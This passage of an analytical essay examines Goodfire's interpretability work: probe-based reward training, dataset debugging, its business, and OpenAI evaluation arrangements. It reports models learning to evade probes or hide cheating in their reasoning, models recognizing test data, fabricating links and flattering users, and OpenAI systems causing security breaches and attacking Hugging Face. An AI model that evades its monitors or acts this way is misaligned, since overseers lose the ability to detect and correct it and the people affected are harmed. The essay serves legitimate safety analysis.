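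Scores on nine of the ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less. The exception was MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The drop is small but awkward for a project about facts. Gemma made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it did not simply start saying less.

A model trained against a probe may learn to fool it. If the probe runs on the activations of the model being trained, and backpropagation runs through the probe, small shifts in those activations can keep the probe from detecting a behaviour that hasn't changed. The team therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The frozen copy processes the new model's text, and the new model receives only a score, which it can raise only by writing something different. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy,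 but improving the corrections was apparently easier. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. McGrath said on The Cognitive Revolution that when the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it found a way to fool the probe.

He and Balsam don't treat this as a general guarantee. Balsam would not currently use such techniques to make a model less deceptive, and McGrath would not use them on a frontier model. Hallucinations are a safer test case because people can check the results with a web search.

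The main results do not compare RLFR with ordinary fine-tuning, though that would have been a natural comparison. Before reinforcement learning began, the team already had 75,536 successful corrections and 101,001 correct retractions, all written by Gemma and approved by Gemini. A developer could simply fine-tune Gemma on those. RLFR may well be better, since it scores fresh attempts as the model improves, but the experiment does not show by how much.

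### Debugging data before training

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, from June 2026, addresses an earlier stage, when a developer has a dataset but hasn't trained on it. The data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It also learns any incidental differences between the two, such as emojis or flattery.

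Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues give the full method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They ran Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, through a version of Llama-3.1-8B and used an SAE to see which features were more active in the preferred answers. From this they predicted which groups of features training would strengthen, then trained the model to test the predictions. The predictions matched the changes with an R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit) for behaviour across the whole dataset, and 0.58 for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt. They measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so these figures may overstate the method's accuracy.

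The predictions led to some surprising discoveries. Training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, partly because some preferred answers complied when a prompt presented the request as fiction. It also taught them to invent web links on sensitive topics and to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. One cluster of examples rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci, notes that Goodfire could trace these behaviours to individual pairs because the whole dataset is public.

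Bhalla and colleagues also put the idea of not fighting backprop into mathematical form. If training maximizes a reward r while keeping the model close to where it started, the best solution is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, each concept multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor. A developer can then use reward shaping to cancel an unwanted concept's factor, replacing r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering instead raise the old probability of answers that express the concept during training, so the reward adds less.

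The researchers first tested these methods on a fault they had deliberately introduced. They added mentions of goblins to the training answers for 5% of the prompts, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to a set of test questions. The interventions greatly reduced how often it did so.

Faults that were already in the data proved harder to remove:

- **Refusals.** Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering did poorly until the researchers applied it to the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones, and they suspect that the model had found a way around the first version.
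- **Formatting.** Every method had strong side effects. Reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold type, also reduced others, such as emojis and tables. SAE features caused less of this but also had less effect on their target.
- **Narrow behaviours.** The team tried to suppress the invented links, the physics flattery, the fan fiction and a tendency to recognize test datasets. Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial.

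Bhalla and colleagues attribute the side effects to their mathematical assumption that concepts contribute to the reward independently. Bold type and emojis both belong to a broader "style", so the equation treats them as separate even though the model partly treats them as one concept.

Removing bad examples and retraining is ordinary practice. Interpretability adds a list of what to look for. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the dataset can only guess what another model will learn from it, but the main experiments do not test that approach. A language model told to look for compliance with harmful requests would probably have found the fictional ones. Nobody would have told it to look for the fish, so they are better evidence for the method, although a language model asked to list anything odd might have found them too.

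### Precision engineering or alchemy

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, its platform for model design. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico combines an AI agent that plans and runs experiments with a workspace for training and debugging models.

In April 2026, MIT Technology Review described an experiment in which Goodfire's researchers intervened inside a model while it answered a question about disclosure. The answer flipped nine times in ten, so the researchers had evidently found something that it depended on. But a line in the prompt telling the model to favour openness might have worked as often, and fine-tuning could have made the change permanent. A developer would also need to know what else had changed, since a model that discloses more in general might be worse at protecting private information.

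Another of Silico's examples is language models' common error of saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In Bible verses and software versions, 9.11 does come after 9.9, so a model may be applying the wrong convention. Fine-tuning on decimals would probably fix the error without anyone examining the model's internals. But if a developer found that the features for verses or versions were active during the comparison, they would know the cause and could check whether it was causing errors in other calculations.

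Ho calls the goal "precision engineering". Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replies that Goodfire is "adding precision to the alchemy". Ho would not object to "alchemy" as a description of current practice, since he told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that training a model was almost "witchcraft". They disagree about how far Goodfire has moved beyond it. The published evidence favors Bereska. Engineers are expected to know what else will change when they change one part, and Goodfire's researchers could predict what a dataset would teach much better than they could remove a single lesson from it. But precise measurement also helped turn alchemy into chemistry, so Bereska's description is compatible with Ho being right later.

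## Selling interpretability and relying on it for safety

A tool can find buyers long before it amounts to precision engineering. Ho expects the buyers of interpretability to want much the same things as people who worry about AI. In his July 2025 essay for Goodfire, he proposes using the same tools to audit, compare, debug and edit models, all of which a company selling a chatbot has its own reasons to do. Ho says that safety alone would justify the work, but he also wants to unlock "the full potential of artificial intelligence".

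The two interests overlap most where somebody has to answer for a model's decisions. Ho's examples are medical diagnosis and finance, where he thinks companies may eventually need to trace how a model reaches its answers before they can use it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Roelof Botha asked how long it would be before a court called Ho as a witness to explain a model's behavior, and Ho guessed a few years. Both sides in such a trial would need an explanation but would want different ones, so it would matter who paid the expert.

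### Products, prices and customers

Goodfire launched Ember, its early flagship product, in December 2024. Contrary Research describes it as an online service that let developers shape a model's behaviour by adjusting its features directly. Silico, the current platform, began as an internal tool. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 a month for each user, according to The Cognitive Revolution. They can also buy a research engagement, in which Goodfire's engineers work on the customer's problem. An engagement can easily cost a million dollars or more.

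Goodfire is a public benefit company, and it plans special prices and grants for safety researchers. The plan is welcome, but it also suggests that the market alone won't get these tools to the people most eager to look for danger.

Investors put $7 million into Goodfire in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, in a round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. When Goodfire announced the 2026 round, it named Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners and described designing models and making scientific discoveries as the two main uses for its platform.

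It isn't obvious which customers could justify Goodfire's valuation. Neel Nanda debated this with critics in the comments on his essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). One critic could not see where more than $1.2 billion of future profit would come from, if not from helping the leading AI companies train their models. Nanda thought that would be a bad plan because there are only about five such companies and each could reproduce the research itself. He doubted that any would pay more than about $25 million. In Goodfire's place, he would sell to the many smaller companies that fine-tune open models. He admitted that he was somewhat confused about the business too, though he thought that scientific discoveries might be lucrative and that investors sometimes make very speculative bets.

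### The Alzheimer's finding

Goodfire's best-known scientific result comes from its work with Prima Mente, a company that built a model of epigenetic data, meaning data on the chemical marks on DNA that influence which genes are active. The model predicts Alzheimer's diagnoses from cell-free DNA, fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's researchers examined the model's internals and found that it was basing its predictions on the fragments' length. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the model represents length along a nearly continuous curve, much as language models place numbers on a helix.

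Goodfire calls fragment length a "novel class of biomarkers" for Alzheimer's, and the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes). Researchers can check whether the model relies on length by changing how it represents length and seeing whether its predictions change. Showing that doctors can learn something about Alzheimer's from length requires a separate test of whether it predicts the disease in new patients at other clinics.

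The medical claim is harder to establish because fragment length also depends on how people handle the blood. A sample that stands too long picks up longer pieces of DNA from white cells as they break down. If one clinic supplied most of the patients and another most of the healthy volunteers, a model could learn to tell the clinics apart. The host of The Cognitive Revolution was more cautious than Goodfire, saying that the result suggested a new direction for research.

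Still, this example supports Ho's claim that one technology serves both commercial and safety ends. Prima Mente had a working model, and Goodfire showed what the model was relying on. The finding could be a discovery about the disease or a bug, depending on whether length reflects biology or how the samples were handled. A customer would pay to learn either, and a safety auditor would ask the same kind of question about why a model trusted or deceived somebody. This use of interpretability also leaves the inspection tools as good as they were, because nobody trained the model to satisfy them.

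### Training against the inspector

Intentional design does use such tools in training, and many safety researchers object to that. The day after McGrath published his essay on the subject, Satya Benson posted *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. Benson wrote that the plan seemed to be an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which is training a model on the output of the tool that people use to inspect it, and asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. Critics expect that, under enough training pressure, the model will learn to carry out the same unwanted reasoning in a form that the tool can't detect.

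The usual precedent is OpenAI's finding that penalizing signs of cheating in the reasoning a model writes before it answers can teach the model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe uninformative even if the training partly works. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe catches 90 of those. Developers then train the model to avoid whatever the probe catches. If this goes well, only the ten deceptive answers that the probe missed remain. If it goes badly, the model still gives 100 deceptive answers, but all of a kind that the probe misses. The probe detects no deception in either case, so developers can't use it to distinguish the two. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because training leaves in place whatever deception it doesn't penalize.

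Benson pointed out that Goodfire's proposed method differs from this because it splits the gradient into meaningful parts and selects among them, but wasn't sure the difference mattered. One commenter compared the proposal to a really clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another replied that the difference would matter only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they did not understand. McGrath describes a similar escape in his own account of fighting backprop, so he can hardly dismiss this worry.

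Steven Byrnes, who took no view on Goodfire, gave a reason to think that rewards based on internal states can work. People seem to react innately to the belief that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away and out of sight. The reaction depends on an internal belief, yet compassion doesn't wear off with age, as it might if brains learned to cheat their own reward. Byrnes would like a theory that explains when such rewards are safe, but expects it to look quite different from Goodfire's work. His example shows that the idea isn't hopeless in principle, but not how to apply it to a language model.

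Nanda defended the research more directly in his essay. All training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of good behaviour, he argued, and he saw no fundamental reason why measures of behaviour should be acceptable and measures of internals forbidden. He thought the details would decide how dangerous a method was:

- Retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, to keep up with the model, worries him more than leaving it fixed. A model that escapes a fixed probe may still be readable by a new one, whereas repeated retraining puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe.
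- The purpose matters too. He would not mind developers using internals to improve a model's coding style, but using them to make a model safe might do more damage to the tools that people need for auditing it.

He also questioned how much there was to lose, since he knew of no model lie detector that he trusted. That is a fair point about the present, but the critics want to protect a check they expect to need later, when models are harder to test by their behaviour. One critic added that AI companies tend to assume a technique is harmless until someone shows otherwise, and would probably adopt a useful one before anyone had checked. Nanda replied that researchers should therefore do the checking now.

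### One set of tools for training, another for testing

McGrath accepts that there is "a real tension". In his essay for Goodfire, he suggests training a model with one set of interpretability tools and testing it with another. This split makes some sense because training tools run constantly and so must use little compute, a job that SAEs would suit. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so the testing tools can be much slower. For testing, McGrath suggests AI agents that investigate a model at length, and "activation oracles", which are models that answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.

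In the invented example, suppose a second tool, not used in training, also catches 90% of deception. If its blind spots are unrelated to the probe's, it finds about nine deceptive answers in the good case and about 90 in the bad one, so the developers can tell which case they are in. If it has the same blind spots, it finds none in either case.

McGrath himself raises the risk that interpretability tools share blind spots. The most successful tools so far make the same assumption about how models represent concepts, and he writes that relying on a common principle such as superposition limits how different the tools can be. If a model learned to represent something in a way that one tool could not express, the others might miss it too. He is more hopeful about oracles and agents because they assume less. If Cammarata is right that people can read neurons directly, researchers would also have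 tools that do not depend on superposition.

McGrath calls every solution of this kind "currently hypothetical" and says researchers would have to test it extensively before using it anywhere near a frontier model. He says the critics' plan to use interpretability only for testing has already been through such tests, though Nanda thinks it isn't yet settled whether interpretability is useful even for that. Goodfire's evidence that its tools can still work after being used in training comes from the RLFR experiment, where the probes kept working, and, McGrath writes, from similar results elsewhere. That is encouraging, but the experiment dealt with hallucinations, which are easy to check without looking inside the model, and the split is most necessary for faults that are hard to check that way.

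McGrath's proposal also changes Ho's claim. The critics fear an arrangement in which the same tools shape a model and then certify it. He would use the same science for training and certification, but developers would keep the two sets of tools strictly separate. Buyers are much more likely to pay for the training tools, since those improve the product. Somebody has to insist that developers run the tests, and that they don't use them for training when a deadline is close and the model keeps failing.

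### Better control and faster progress

A second objection is that better control of training will speed up AI development as a whole. McGrath's essay strongly supports this objection. He expects models to learn from fewer examples, with feedback in ordinary language, and predicts a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for the same computing power. These would be gains in capability. Safety and capability are also hard to separate, since a model that stops cheating on its coding tasks is both safer and more useful.

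Goodfire answers that its goal is to extract knowledge from models that are superhuman in one scientific field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. McGrath writes that the company is not trying to build a superintelligence that improves itself, and that he does not want to. Others seem to be racing towards general superintelligence, so he thinks it is right to speed up alignment techniques that might keep pace with them. Dan Balsam also signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier", which he discussed with The Cognitive Revolution.

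This is a believable account of what Goodfire wants, but the objection is about what its customers will do. A method that makes training more efficient will work for any company that gets hold of it, including those in the race McGrath describes. His refusal to publish some methods in full slows their spread but also makes them harder for outsiders to test.

### A company outside the large laboratories

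Ho gave Sequoia Capital two reasons for not doing this work inside a large AI company. The first was that interpretability teams there mostly study their own company's models, while Goodfire can compare and learn from language, image, video and genomic models with different designs. The range of Goodfire's published work supports this. The second was that the field needs "a unique third-party perspective". This is a claim about trust as well as science, and being a separate company is not enough to establish it.

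Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 round, and Ho said he thought it was Anthropic's first investment. He attributed it to a shared belief that interpretability has to arrive before extremely capable AI. That may well be the reason, but the investment also gives Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a financial interest in a company that might one day judge its models or its rivals'.

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer about acquiring it. At the time, OpenAI's staff were scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The price discussed was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Earlier in the year, Nanda had wondered whether a startup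 might make money from the leading companies by being bought for its staff, but he had in mind a price far below $5 billion.

The talks are good evidence for part of what Ho claims, because a dangerous fault had become an urgent business problem and a leading developer went looking for people who could explain it. The talks also show how easily the outside perspective could disappear. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it believed it could be more valuable on its own. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, leaves readers to judge the company's motives. Turning down that much money suggests that Ho takes independence seriously, although a founder who expected the company to be worth far more later might have done the same.

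### Helping OpenAI and vouching for it

On 16 November, the day The Information published its report, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards from within the company. Goodfire's task differs from that of the other three. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" along the way.

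Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. His description fits whether or not OpenAI pays for the work, because it depends on who receives the results and what they are for.

The other groups' terms show the difference. Apollo Research will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, has editorial control of its report and will disclose which access requests OpenAI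 refused. Transluce will also give an unredacted version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Even Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Critics thought the whole programme fell short. After OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought evaluators found out what they were missing by talking to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired in October, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors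 have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Korbak's complaint was about all four groups, but it applies especially well to Goodfire's role. That role could still be useful. If Goodfire finds a fault during a training run, OpenAI may be able to correct it before anybody uses the model, which is what Ho said good debugging tools would make possible. An outside report published months later could not do that. But OpenAI decides what to do about the fault, and the public may learn only the general lesson. "Learnings and findings" could mean a candid account of a particular model or a paper about a new kind of probe.

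Accounting firms face the same conflict. Since 2002, American law has barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, because a firm is unlikely to be hard on its own work or on a valued client. Goodfire would have a technical conflict as well as a financial one. If its tools help OpenAI decide how to train a model, they are no longer an independent test of that model, even if Goodfire refuses to be acquired. Another group would have to vouch for the model, with tools that OpenAI had not used in training.
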